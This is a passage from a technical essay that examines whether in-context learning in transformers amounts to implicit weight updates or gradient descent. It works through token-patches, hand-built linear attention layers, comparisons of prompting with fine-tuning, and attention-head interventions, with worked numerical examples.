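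*QuaRot* also rotates a model's activations and makes matching rotations to its weights. This rewriting doesn't change the minimal patch's effect on any input, because rotations preserve lengths and angles. Folding stretches some entries relative to others, which generally changes the patch's effect.

### Prediction under intervention

A better reason to prefer one patch would be that it still matches the prompted model on other queries. In the example, a single test at (1, −1) would be enough to choose among the three patches in the table. A patch that kept passing such tests would be a good summary of what the prompt does.

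Passing these tests would not show that the model updates itself, because the tests compare only outputs. A claim about mechanism also has to predict what happens when we change something inside the prompted model. For example, if the context has its effect in the last few blocks, blocking attention to the prompt in all the earlier blocks should leave the answer unchanged.

However, interventions inside the model can't show that one patch is the real update, because the model keeps using the stored W. If we replaced the attention output (3, 1) with (1, 1) while the model ran with the prompt, multiplying by W with any exact patch added would give (3, 1), but the model would multiply by W alone and get (1, 1).

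### Several explanations for one network

Interpretability research has a more general version of this problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the field's standards pick out a single explanation of a network's behaviour. They call this uniqueness identifiability, a term from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if data can determine its value.

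Researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every part that connects the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of the neurons as logic gates per circuit. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that could implement them. They found 159 mappings from the algorithms to the network that gave perfect results when they swapped internal values between inputs, with at least one mapping for each algorithm.

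As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. Choosing the simplest interpretation did not narrow them to one.

These explanations had to pass much harder tests than a token-patch, which has to match at only one input. The circuits had to give the right answer on all the validation data, and the mappings also had to hold under interventions. Prediction under intervention can therefore rule out many candidates and still leave more than one. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might differ from their toy networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

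The results of Sutter and colleagues suggest that where a computation appears to happen can also depend on the method. In a small network trained on the earlier task with pairs of objects, they compared simple linear maps with more flexible ones. With linear maps, the match to the expected algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the relevant information was easy to find, but with flexible maps it was nearly perfect in every layer. Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect map in their theorem as a form of extreme overfitting, and that description could also apply to a token-patch, which has m(d − 1) free numbers and only one input to match.

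Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable if they all predict and control the network well. They point to Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the physical world in different terms but make identical predictions. This defence doesn't work for rival token-patches, because their predictions differ as soon as the input changes.

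## Evidence from constructed and small trained models

Infinitely many weight changes match a prompt's effect at one token, so the claim that a model learns by updating itself needs other evidence. In the Google papers, the proposed evidence is the form of the update. Dherin and colleagues write their token-by-token sequence of weight matrices as gradient descent, and Goldwaser and colleagues do the same for the output matrices of models such as Llama and Falcon. Engineers train networks by gradient descent, so this form could be evidence of learning, depending on the loss, the quantity that gradient descent reduces.

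### Losses made to order

In ordinary training, engineers choose the loss before they start, and it usually measures the model's error on a set of examples. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each step moves the weights the opposite way:

W(i+1) = W(i) − h∇L(W(i))

where the learning rate h sets the size of the step.

Now take any sequence of matrices, and call the steps between them G(i), so that W(i+1) = W(i) + G(i). For each step, define the loss

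Lᵢ(W) = −trace(G(i)ᵀW) / h

The trace here multiplies each entry of G(i) by the matching entry of W and adds up the products. The loss is therefore linear in W, and its gradient is −G(i)/h for every W. One step of gradient descent adds h × G(i)/h, which is G(i). So every sequence of matrices is gradient descent on some sequence of linear losses.

For example, a single weight that goes from 2 to 5 and then to 1 follows gradient descent with step size h = 1, first on the loss −3W and then on the loss 4W. The same is true of a share price that closes at 2, then 5, then 1.

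Dherin and colleagues use this construction in the proof in the 2026 version of their paper. They set h to 1/‖a‖², build each loss from the difference between two successive attention outputs, and rely on the rule that the gradient of trace(AᵀW) is A. The loss contains no target or prediction error. It also has no minimum, because −3W keeps falling as W grows. By contrast, the gradient of a squared error depends on the remaining error, so it shrinks as the fit improves.

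The relabelling therefore adds no evidence of learning. Calling the steps "gradient descent" would be informative if we could specify the loss without looking at the steps, for instance as the squared error on the examples in the prompt.

### A least-squares step by hand

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) chose the weights of a linear attention layer by hand so that its output equals the result of one gradient step on the squared error over the prompt's examples. Linear attention leaves out the softmax.

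The version with single numbers is short. The prompt has n examples, each a token that holds an input xᵢ and a label yᵢ, followed by a query x whose label the model has to predict. The regression model is y = wx, and its loss is

L(w) = (1/2n) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

At w = 0 the gradient is −(1/n) Σ xᵢyᵢ, so one step with learning rate η gives w = (η/n) Σ xᵢyᵢ. The prediction for the query is then

wx = (η/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

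Linear attention can compute the right-hand side directly. It multiplies each example's input xᵢ by the query x to get a score, multiplies that score by the label yᵢ, and sums the results. The hand-chosen weights select xᵢ for the score and yᵢ for the value, and supply the factor η/n.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3 and η is 0.2. Gradient descent averages 1 × 2 and 2 × 4 to get 5, then multiplies by 0.2, so w is 1 and the prediction is 3. Attention computes 2 × (1 × 3) = 6 and 4 × (2 × 3) = 24, averages them to get 15, and multiplies by 0.2, which also gives 3. The correct answer is 6, so one step gets halfway there.

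A second layer can then take another step. The first layer also subtracts the prediction made with w = 1 from each example's label, which turns the labels 2 and 4 into 1 and 2. The same calculation on these remainders adds 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5, and the prediction rises to 4.5. The second step is half as large as the first because half the error is left. We could have predicted this halving from the squared error alone, whereas the linear losses would have fitted steps of any size.

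Even in this construction, the transformer's own weights stay the same. The number w does change, but it belongs to a regression model that we use to describe the layer. The layer need not compute w, because attention normally multiplies xᵢ by x first, so w never appears as a separate quantity. The construction is therefore an example of a model that runs a learning algorithm on its prompt without modifying itself.

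### What the architecture allows and what training favours

An existence proof like this shows capacity, meaning that some setting of the weights makes the layer perform the step. It doesn't show that training finds that setting, and the same layer can do many other things. In the single-number case, its score can use any mix q₁xᵢ + q₂yᵢ, and its value any mix p₁xᵢ + p₂yᵢ. The slope that it applies to the query is then

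p₁q₁·mean(x²) + (p₁q₂ + p₂q₁)·mean(xy) + p₂q₂·mean(y²)

where the means are over the examples. The hand-chosen weights have p₁ = q₂ = 0, which leaves only mean(xy). With p₁ = q₁ = 1 and the other two at zero, the slope would be mean(x²), which is 2.5 in the example no matter what the labels are. A layer with those weights could not learn a task from its prompt.

If every slope is as likely in training as its negative, the best layer uses only mean(xy). Reversing the sign of a task's slope reverses the sign of every label, which changes the sign of mean(xy) but leaves mean(x²) and mean(y²) unchanged. Those two therefore can't distinguish a slope of 2 from a slope of −2, and using them only adds error. If the inputs also come from a standard normal distribution, the best learning rate for n examples is n/(n + 2), and the average squared error is 2/(n + 2) of the error from always predicting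 zero. With ten examples, that fraction is one sixth.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* that a single layer of linear attention has the lowest average error over random regression tasks when it performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix before taking the step. The result holds for inputs with any number of entries. With many examples, the matrix is close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance, so it compensates for inputs that vary more in some directions than in others.

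Preconditioning does not bring back the triviality, because the matrix is part of the layer's weights and is the same for every prompt. Choosing a separate matrix for each prompt would bring it back, since for any nonzero gradient and any desired step, some matrix maps the gradient to the step.

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves a similar theorem, and the proof helps explain the result. Training pushes the layer's predictions towards those of ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), which is the best possible method for these tasks. A single layer of linear attention can't carry out ridge regression exactly, and one gradient step is the closest it can get. The step therefore reflects the limits of the layer as much as any tendency of transformers to learn gradient descent.

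These theorems are about where the training loss is lowest, and training might not get there. For a single layer, Ahn and colleagues report that another group soon proved that it does. For deeper networks, two of their three theorems concern critical points, where the loss is locally flat but may not be at a minimum. Two of the three also restrict the weights to a form in which every setting performs preconditioned gradient descent, so training can only produce versions of that algorithm.

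### Small transformers trained on regression

Other groups, working earlier or at the same time, found that transformers trained on regression can predict about as well as models fitted by standard methods such as gradient descent. To see whether training also produces the hand-built weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained linear-attention models on random linear functions of ten inputs, with ten examples in each prompt and new tasks at every training step. They compared a single trained layer with the hand-built layer, whose learning rate they had tuned on 10,000 tasks.

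On another 10,000 tasks, the trained and constructed layers made almost the same predictions, and their predictions responded to changes in the query in almost the same way. After a correction for scale, the two sets of weights also matched closely enough that a layer with their average had the same loss.

The errors of both layers also rose sharply when the inputs were larger than in training, because a learning rate that suits small inputs overshoots on large ones. A layer that had learned to solve the regression exactly would not have had this problem. This is good evidence that the trained layer performs a gradient step, and it is stronger than the evidence from the identity, because training could have produced other weights.

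Trained models with several layers usually had lower error than the same number of plain gradient steps. To match them, von Oswald and colleagues used a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to speed up the descent. For a five-layer model they had to tune two numbers per layer, and averaging the trained and constructed weights now raised the loss. GD++ still matched the trained model's errors on inputs outside the training range. Ahn and colleagues later found that GD++ corresponds to a critical point of the training loss when the inputs vary equally in all directions. The evidence that deeper models use a gradient-based algorithm is therefore reasonable but weaker than for one layer, and the algorithm is not plain gradient descent.

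The result also depends on the format of the prompt. In the main experiments, each token held an input together with its label. When inputs and labels came as separate tokens, a two-layer model matched one gradient step instead of two, apparently because it used its first layer to copy each label to the token with its input. This worked only with a softmax in the first layer. The match with gradient descent was worse in models with softmax attention and normalisation, which are closer to real transformers. von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

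### The comparison with fine-tuning

Dherin and colleagues' experiments use similar tasks but test less. In the comparison with fine-tuning, the inputs have two entries, and the curves are averages over 100 trials. The learning rate for fine-tuning was fixed at 0.01 in the 2025 version and tuned in the 2026 version. In the 2025 version, they conclude that the two processes differ but "minimize the loss in similar ways".

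Since the curve computed with ΔW is the model's ordinary in-context error, its resemblance to the fine-tuning curve is evidence only about the model's predictions, and fairly weak evidence. The labels have no noise, and two examples almost always determine a linear function of two inputs, so almost any competent method would produce a falling error curve, including one that just copies the label of the most similar example.

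Average error can also hide disagreements between two methods. If the right answer is 6, a method that predicts 5 and a method that predicts 7 both have a squared error of 1. Von Oswald and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the methods' predictions on each task.

Each point on the curve comes from a separate run with a different prompt, so the curve also doesn't trace a process inside the model. In a run with 50 examples, the query comes last and attends to all 50 at once, so the model doesn't first compute the answer it would have given after 49.

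### The directions of the updates

We would learn more if the patch and the fine-tuning update also pointed in the same direction. The usual measure is the cosine between the two matrices, treating each as one long vector. For two rank-one matrices, uvᵀ and rsᵀ, this is the cosine between u and r times the cosine between v and s.

This makes a high cosine harder to interpret. The minimal token-patch is a rank-one matrix, Wδ times the row aᵀ. A fine-tuning step on one example is also rank-one, with an error signal as its column and the MLP's input for that example as its row. Both rows are inputs to the same MLP, so if attention returns similar vectors for most tokens, the rows will be similar whatever the task is.

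The right baseline for the cosine also depends on the structure of the matrices. In Dherin and colleagues' model, W has 128 rows and 32 columns, and two random matrices of that shape typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative. If both matrices are rank-one and share the same row vector, only their column vectors can differ, and the typical cosine rises to about 0.09.

Innocenti and Achour measured alignments between the updates for different tokens in five-layer transformers trained on regression. Within each block, some tokens' updates were more alike than others, and this pattern looked similar across blocks. The last token's updates in different blocks showed no particular structure at any point in training.

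In this set-up, all the updates within a block have the same row, because every token is compared with a single baseline, the query on its own. The baseline also affects the columns. If f is the MLP's input for the query alone and gᵢ is its input at token i with the context present, the column is W(gᵢ − f). Let W be the identity matrix, and let f, g₁ and g₂ be vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. Then g₁ and g₂ have a cosine of 0, but g₁ − f and g₂ − f have a cosine of 0.5. Some positive alignment between columns can therefore come from the baseline alone.

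To find out how much of an alignment reflects learning, researchers could run three controls: repeat the measurement on a model with untrained weights, shuffle the labels among the examples, and compare only the columns. If the alignment remained after the labels were shuffled, for instance, it would not depend on the task. Innocenti and Achour plotted alignments at several stages of training, which partly serves as the first control, but they didn't report the other two. The 2025 version of the fine-tuning comparison includes only losses, all from a trained model with correct labels.

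### Attention and recurrent layers

In the 2026 version, Dherin and colleagues also replaced the attention layer with a standard recurrent layer, which reads the examples in order and carries a summary vector from one to the next. They set its width to 64 to match the scale of the attention model's parameters, trained it for 10,000 steps, and compared the sizes of the updates. The theorem holds for both layers but doesn't determine the sizes of the updates, so this comparison measures something about the trained models.

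It is not clear that the size of an update measures learning. The hash layer can have large updates and learn nothing, and a task may require only a small change in the right direction. Size also depends on how we write down the model. In the 2×2 example, we could multiply the attention output by 10 and divide W by 10. The block would compute the same function, but the norm of the minimal patch would fall from about 1.41 to 0.14. Dividing the patch's norm by the norm of W would remove this ambiguity.

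Differences between the layers may also come from their design. Fairly even attention produces shrinking updates without any training, whereas a recurrent layer overwrites part of its summary at every step, so the hundredth example can change it as much as the tenth. Measuring untrained versions of both layers would show how much of the difference comes from training. Finding out which layer learns better from its prompt only requires comparing the two models' prediction errors, not computing a patch.

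## Evidence from pretrained language models

The small regression models were trained specifically to learn from examples in a prompt. Language models are instead pretrained to predict the next token of ordinary text, and in-context learning emerges during that training. Researchers therefore have to test pretrained models directly, and the right test depends on what "learns in context" means.

"In-context learning" could mean only that a model's predictions improve when its prompt contains examples. It could also mean that the model acquires a new rule rather than recognising a familiar one, or that some process inside the model performs optimisation by holding a candidate solution and adjusting it to reduce an error on the examples.

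A model can do one of these things without the others. If it already knows how to translate English into French, two examples can improve its answers just by showing it what the user wants. A model that copies the label of the most similar example can pick up a new rule, at least roughly, without optimising anything. A layer that takes gradient steps can still predict badly, as von Oswald and colleagues' layers did when the inputs were larger than in training.

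Dherin and colleagues' identity holds whether attention recognised a task, copied a label or took a gradient step. To tell these apart, we need tests whose results depend on which happened.

### Similarity to fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues supplemented their algebra with experiments on two pretrained GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. They compared prompting with fine-tuning on six text-classification datasets. For the fine-tuning, they took one step on each example from the prompt, in the same order, and changed only the key and value matrices in the attention layers.

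The first comparison covered items that the model got wrong without examples and right after fine-tuning. Prompting also got 86% of these right with the smaller model and 89% with the larger one. But prompting was usually much more accurate than fine-tuning, so we should expect a large overlap. On the sentiment test SST2, fine-tuning raised the larger model's accuracy only to 76.9%. Prompting cut its error rate from 28.6% to 5%, so it must have corrected at least 82% of the original errors, regardless of which ones fine-tuning corrected. On SST5, which has five labels, prompting got 46.5% of all items right but 72% of those that fine-tuning had corrected. That overlap is more interesting, although some items may be easy for any method.

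For their other main evidence, they measured how the examples changed the attention output vector at the last token in each layer, and how fine-tuning changed the same vector. The cosine between the two changes averaged 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger one, compared with about zero for random changes. They concluded that it is reasonable to understand in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

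### Untrained models

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) re-examined these scores in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* and found that Dai and colleagues had rescaled each attention output to length 1 before subtracting, which can make unrelated changes look similar.

Rescaling can produce a positive cosine between unrelated changes. Let z be the attention output without examples, with length 1. Add to it, separately, two random vectors r and r′, each with squared length 3 and at right angles to z and to each other. Both sums have length 2, so rescaling them to length 1 halves them. Subtracting z then leaves (r − z)/2 and (r′ − z)/2, whose cosine is 1/4. This is higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported, though smaller random vectors would give a lower cosine. When Deutch and colleagues left out the rescaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.187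 to 0.102.

They also ran the comparison on a model with untrained weights, which can't learn in context. The table gives the cosines for five of the datasets. The lower two rows use a second measure, which compares the changes in attention weights (how much the last token attends to each query token) instead of attention outputs.

| | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs, trained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
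| Attention outputs, untrained | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Attention weights, trained | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attention weights, untrained | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

For attention outputs, the untrained model scored about as well as the trained one. Deutch and colleagues call this strong evidence against the claim that prompting mimics fine-tuning of the model itself, but it seems only to remove the evidence for that claim. If a model that can't learn in context gets the same score, the score doesn't measure in-context learning, but the trained model might still be doing something the score doesn't measure. The results for attention weights are also more mixed than their summary suggests, because the trained model did clearly better on SST5 and somewhat better on Subj.

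Their second objection is that information moves through the layers in a different order in prompting than in fine-tuning. When a model reads a prompt, what happens at layer 5 depends only on that layer and the ones below it. In fine-tuning, the error passes down from the output, so the change to layer 5 also depends on every layer above it. A single pass through the model can't ordinarily do that calculation.

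Deutch and colleagues therefore tried a variant of gradient descent in which each layer predicts the next token itself and learns only from the error in that prediction. Average similarity to prompting rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention weights. These scores are still low, and the variant also made larger updates, which may explain some of the gain. A defender of the original claim could also reply that pretraining has already fitted the lower layers to the ones above, so a lower layer might approximate the right change without receiving the error. The layer-order objection rules out the standard procedure for computing gradients, but not every approximation to its result.

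### The order of the examples

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) uses a stricter definition of equivalence. An algorithm is equivalent to prompting only if the weights it produces from the examples match the prompted model on every query. A token-patch doesn't meet this definition because it changes with the query.

An algorithm that meets the definition must be exactly as sensitive as prompting to the order of the examples. Prompting depends on that order, but plain gradient descent does not, because it averages over all the examples before each step. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from AGNews, a news-topic dataset, in ten different orders, and measured how much the model's output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied more with prompting than with fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning used SGD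 or Adam, common variants that can process a few examples at a time.

Sensitivity to order is a good argument against plain gradient descent on the whole set of examples. Deutch and colleagues point out that it is weaker against Dai and colleagues, who took one step per example in sequence. Shen and colleagues trained for 200 passes over the examples and measured every 20, so their comparison leaves out the single pass that Dai and colleagues used. Order probably matters most in that pass, because sensitivity to order fell as training went on.

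The effect of order may also depend on the number of examples. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) used up to 100 examples and found that shuffling them changed average accuracy only slightly. Accuracy is a coarser measure than output probabilities, so the two results are compatible.

### Prompting and fine-tuning compared

Shen and colleagues also compared the ten tokens a model rated most likely to come next after prompting and after fine-tuning. These two lists overlapped less than the lists produced by two prompts with the same examples in different orders. The difference appeared on four datasets and with several learning rates.

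However, they found that fine-tuned versions of the same model, with different learning rates and training times, also usually shared few of these tokens. Because two gradient descent runs often differ by this measure, a low overlap between prompting and fine-tuning doesn't tell us much about the algorithm behind the prompted answers. The accuracy results are more informative. After fine-tuning on eight examples, LLaMA-7B got 42% of AGNews items right, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%. Prompting generally did better than fine-tuning when examples were few. Shen and colleagues suggest that the prompted model may recognise the task and use what it already knows about it.

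They also argue from the weights. If we scaled von Oswald and colleagues' hand-built layer up to LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in its key and query matrices would be zero, whereas LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This argument seems weak, because rotations like those in *QuaRot* would fill in the zeros without changing what the model computes.

Confavreux, Singh and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with a task they designed (*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, 2026). Each input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a straight line divides the grid of pairs into two classes, labelled "Baz" and "Rud". They gave Llama3-8B the same examples in the same order, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, and tested it on all 10,000 pairs.

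The two methods reached similar accuracy at similar speeds but made different mistakes. With the prompt, the model shifted the dividing line towards the diagonal, as if it were partly answering which number is larger. Its line was too steep when the true angle was 30° and too shallow when it was 60°. This shift was smaller with fine-tuning. The activations also differed by the middle layers, where fine-tuning had collapsed them into two opposite clusters, one for each label, while the prompted model still represented the individual inputs.

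Confavreux and colleagues think their results fit inference from pretrained expectations better than literal gradient descent, but they describe their evidence about representations as correlational. The results count against the idea that prompting works like fine-tuning the whole model, but they are weaker evidence against gradient descent on a small internal model. An optimiser that adjusted only a few numbers, using features from pretraining, would also leave the representations of the inputs intact and inherit the biases of those features.

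One result is harder to reconcile with an optimiser of either kind. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, Llama3-8B put every query in the class that came next in the pattern, even when the prompt had placed the same pair of numbers in the other class. A process that reduced its error on the examples would not do this, unless it was fitting the sequence of labels and ignoring the numbers.

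### Known rules and new ones

In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) assume that the pretraining text is a mixture of many hidden tasks, and prove that a model can then work out from a modest number of examples which task a prompt poses. They conclude that, in this setting, in-context learning is more about identifying the task than learning it.

The distinction between learning a rule and selecting one from an existing family is not very sharp. Ordinary linear regression selects one slope from a family of possible slopes, and this still counts as learning. Llama3-8B could probably already separate classes with a line before it was given the "Baz" and "Rud" examples, but it still had to get the line's angle from them. The important questions are how wide the family of available rules is and whether a model can learn a rule outside it.

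There is some evidence that models rely on what they have memorised. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, found that examples in a prompt bring out memorised training data, most effectively when the examples have no labels. Where prompting with examples beat prompting without them, performance correlated very strongly with the amount of memorised data. This is only a correlation, and a model might both recall a dataset and do well on it because it was trained on many similar texts.

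De Wynter tried to remove this influence with nine artificial tasks, such as checking a route through a maze or finding a pattern in a string of symbols. The study collected 1.89 million predictions from each of four models. Average accuracy generally peaked at 50 to 100 examples, many more than researchers usually provide. With enough examples, the models did nearly as well when random words replaced the instructions. They must therefore have worked out the task from the examples, which suggests they did more than look up a task by its description.

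Some of the improvement, however, came from learning the answer format rather than the rule. On one maze task with no instructions, average accuracy rose from 9% with two examples to 77% with 100. The answers were yes or no, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The 9% must largely reflect replies in the wrong format, which de Wynter counted as errors.

The models also did worse on test items that differed more from the examples, especially with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but not a robust form of it. This conclusion depends on a demanding definition of learning, which requires low error even on items from a different distribution. In the standard theory, the examples and the test items come from the same distribution. Conventional methods such as decision trees and nearest neighbours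 also got worse on the shifted items in nearly every task where de Wynter tested them, so prompting shares this weakness with ordinary machine learning. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Niu et al. (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, similarly conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but does not amount to an independent symbolic algorithm.

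### Interventions on attention heads

All of this evidence comes from comparing outputs or activations. Researchers have to change parts of a model to find out which ones produce its in-context learning. Most such work concerns attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each compute their own weighting of the tokens.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares two kinds of attention head in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Function-vector heads carry information about the task. To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the labels in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its average over correctly labeled prompts for the same task, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

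Yin and Steinhardt then disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average over all tasks, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy substantially. Disabling induction heads also seemed to reduce it substantially, but some heads scored highly on both measures. In models with more than a billion weights, when they left the top 2% of function-vector heads intact, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads.

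The results also depended on how in-context learning was measured. An older measure takes the difference between a model's error early in a text and its error later on. On this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which used the older measure, found that disabling most other heads appeared to increase in-context learning. The paper attributes this to damage to the model's ordinary predictions, which leaves more for the context to correct.

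Researchers can also copy activations from one run into another, which they call activation patching. This changes no weights and is unrelated to token-patches. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that copying activations from prompts with ten examples into runs with one example or none steers the model to the answer that follows the rule. The parts of the model that apply the rule must therefore have been able to do so without the examples. This supports recognition over acquisition for the rules in that study.

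Copying can also show that a model does not use some of the information in its activations. A probe, a small classifier that reads activations, may be able to identify a prompt's task from activations that have no effect on the answer. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) demonstrates this difference between what a probe can detect and what affects the answer, and finds that changing the activations at any single position does not transfer a task from one prompt to another.

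These experiments are better evidence about mechanism than similarity scores, but they mostly show where information about the task travels and don't settle how the model obtains it. Function-vector heads could be carrying the name of a task that the model has recognised, or the result of an optimisation in earlier layers. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) tries to separate two such roles, and finds that heads involved in recognising the task attend more to the labels in the examples, while heads involved in mapping the query to the right label attend more to the query. But attention to the query is consistent with many ways of computing an answer, including optimisation.

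### What would show optimisation

A claim about the model's internal variables would be good evidence for an internal optimiser if it correctly predicted the effect of changing one of those variables and failed on a suitable control model.

In the regression example from the hand-built layers, the example inputs were 1 and 2, the query was 3, and the learning rate was 0.2. The first gradient step left errors of 1 and 2 on the examples, and the second raised the prediction from 3 to 4.5. Suppose we think that a pretrained model solves the problem this way and that we have found the activation holding the error on the first example. If we change that error from 1 to 5, the second step should add 0.2 × (1 × 5 + 2 × 2)/2 × 3 = 2.7, making the prediction 5.7. We would not expect that answer from a model that had simply recognised "multiply by two".

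The control matters because a flexible enough search can find almost any variable, as Sutter and colleagues showed with random networks. An untrained model is a useful minimum, but a better control would be a trained model that solves the task equally well by another method, such as copying the label of the nearest example. If the same search also found an "error" variable there, and changing it had the predicted effect, the result would be evidence about the search rather than the model. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) takes a step in this direction for induction heads. It trains models of three sizes under four matched regimes, then compares the effect of disabling induction heads with that of disabling the same number of random heads.

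The token-patch falls far short of this standard, because it exists for every control model and ΔW is not a variable the model computes. The head experiments meet part of it, since they test predictions about interventions and use random heads as controls, but they don't identify a candidate solution or a remaining error.

Pretrained models might still optimise in some looser sense. Deutch and colleagues used scores that assume every layer takes its own gradient step, though they acknowledge that perhaps only some layers do. Shen and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only the value matrix of a single layer, in either the middle or the top of the model, and found similar gaps. They made educated guesses about where an internal regression model might be, because searching every subset of the weights is not feasible.

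A model that doesn't match plain gradient descent could still be running one of many other learning algorithms, including preconditioned gradient descent, ridge regression and Bayesian inference. Even the deeper regression models, whose training was designed to produce in-context learning, didn't run plain gradient descent. In a comment on the Alignment Forum post *paper transformers learn in context by gradient descent*, von Oswald claimed the result only for the simple problems in the paper, and was still looking for a way to test the hypothesis in pretrained models.

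## Evidence from fitting one fixed patch to a prompt

Someone who wants to avoid repeatedly processing the same long prompt may not care how the model uses it, only whether a fixed patch (one weight change for all tokens and queries) could do the same job. The identity guarantees something much weaker than such a patch, although it can seem to guarantee one.

The identity shows that for every token there is a weight change that reproduces the prompt's effect at that token, but not that a single weight change does so for all tokens. Goldwaser and colleagues acknowledge that their updates "do not immediately yield a global update that absorbs the context for every query".

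A fixed patch can exist even when the token-patches differ, depending on the vectors. Dherin and colleagues come close to ruling one out when they infer from their formula's dependence on the token that a single update probably can't be exact. In the 2×2 example, if the prompt adds (2, 0) at both (1, 1) and (1, −1), the two minimal token-patches differ, but [[2, 0], [0, 0]] is exact at both tokens.

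### When one patch is enough

Let δᵢ be the change that the prompt makes to the attention output at token i. If we add the same vector v to the attention output at every token, we reproduce the prompt's effect at token i only when v = δᵢ. A fixed vector is therefore exact only if δᵢ is the same at every token.

A fixed matrix M has to satisfy Maᵢ = Wδᵢ at every token. Multiplying by a matrix preserves sums and multiples, so if a₃ = a₁ + a₂, then Ma₃ = Ma₁ + Ma₂. The required changes must follow the same pattern, with Wδ₃ = Wδ₁ + Wδ₂. In general, whenever some combination of the inputs is zero,

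c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + cₙaₙ = 0,

the same combination of the required changes must also be zero:

c₁Wδ₁ + c₂Wδ₂ + … + cₙWδₙ = 0.

If this holds for every such combination, a suitable M exists. We can build it by picking as many linearly independent inputs as possible and choosing M to give the right change at each of them. Every other input is a linear combination of these, so M gives it the same combination of their changes. The condition guarantees that this is the right change.

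In the running example, suppose the prompt adds (2, 0) at a token where attention gives (1, 1) without the prompt, and adds nothing where attention gives (1, −1). The only matrix that produces both changes is [[1, 1], [0, 0]]. At a third token, where attention gives (2, 0) without the prompt, this matrix adds (2, 0), because (2, 0) = (1, 1) + (1, −1). If the prompt adds (1, 0) there instead, no single matrix matches the prompt's effect at all three tokens.

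Neither condition implies the other. The matrix in this example is exact at the first two tokens, although δ differs between them. If δ is (2, 0) at both (1, 1) and (2, 2), a fixed vector is exact but a matrix isn't, because any matrix that adds (2, 0) at (1, 1) adds (4, 0) at (2, 2). Blocks with residual connections are harder to patch because the patch also has to put δ back into the residual stream, and a bias shift can do this only if δ is the same at every token.

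Strictly speaking, the block's output can sometimes match even when these conditions fail, as in the earlier ReLU example, but nothing guarantees this.

### The least-squares patch

When no exact patch exists, we can look for the one with the smallest total squared error, which is what Mazzawi and colleagues do. The best fixed vector is the average of the δᵢ. The best fixed matrix is

M = (Σ Wδᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹

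provided that the inputs span the whole space, so that the inverse exists.

For the three tokens in the example, the formula gives the patch [[2/3, 1], [0, 0]]. This patch adds 5/3, −1/3 and 4/3 to the top entry, while the prompt adds 2, 0 and 1. It is off by 1/3 at every token, including the two where [[1, 1], [0, 0]] is exact. The best vector, (1, 0), is exact at the third token and off by 1 at the other two.

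Mazzawi and colleagues argue that this justifies the common practice of building steering vectors from average differences in activations. But the average minimises the squared error for any list of vectors, related or not, so the result doesn't show whether the best fixed vector is any good. For example, if δ is (2, 0) at half of the tokens and (−2, 0) at the other half, the average is zero and adding it changes nothing.

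### Perfect fits that prove nothing

A fixed patch can also look much better than it is. If the inputs are linearly independent, only the trivial combination of them is zero, so the matrix condition holds automatically. Whatever the targets are, some matrix then fits them. For instance, the matrix [[1, −5], [4, 3]] produces the arbitrarily chosen changes (−4, 7) at (1, 1) and (6, 1) at (1, −1).

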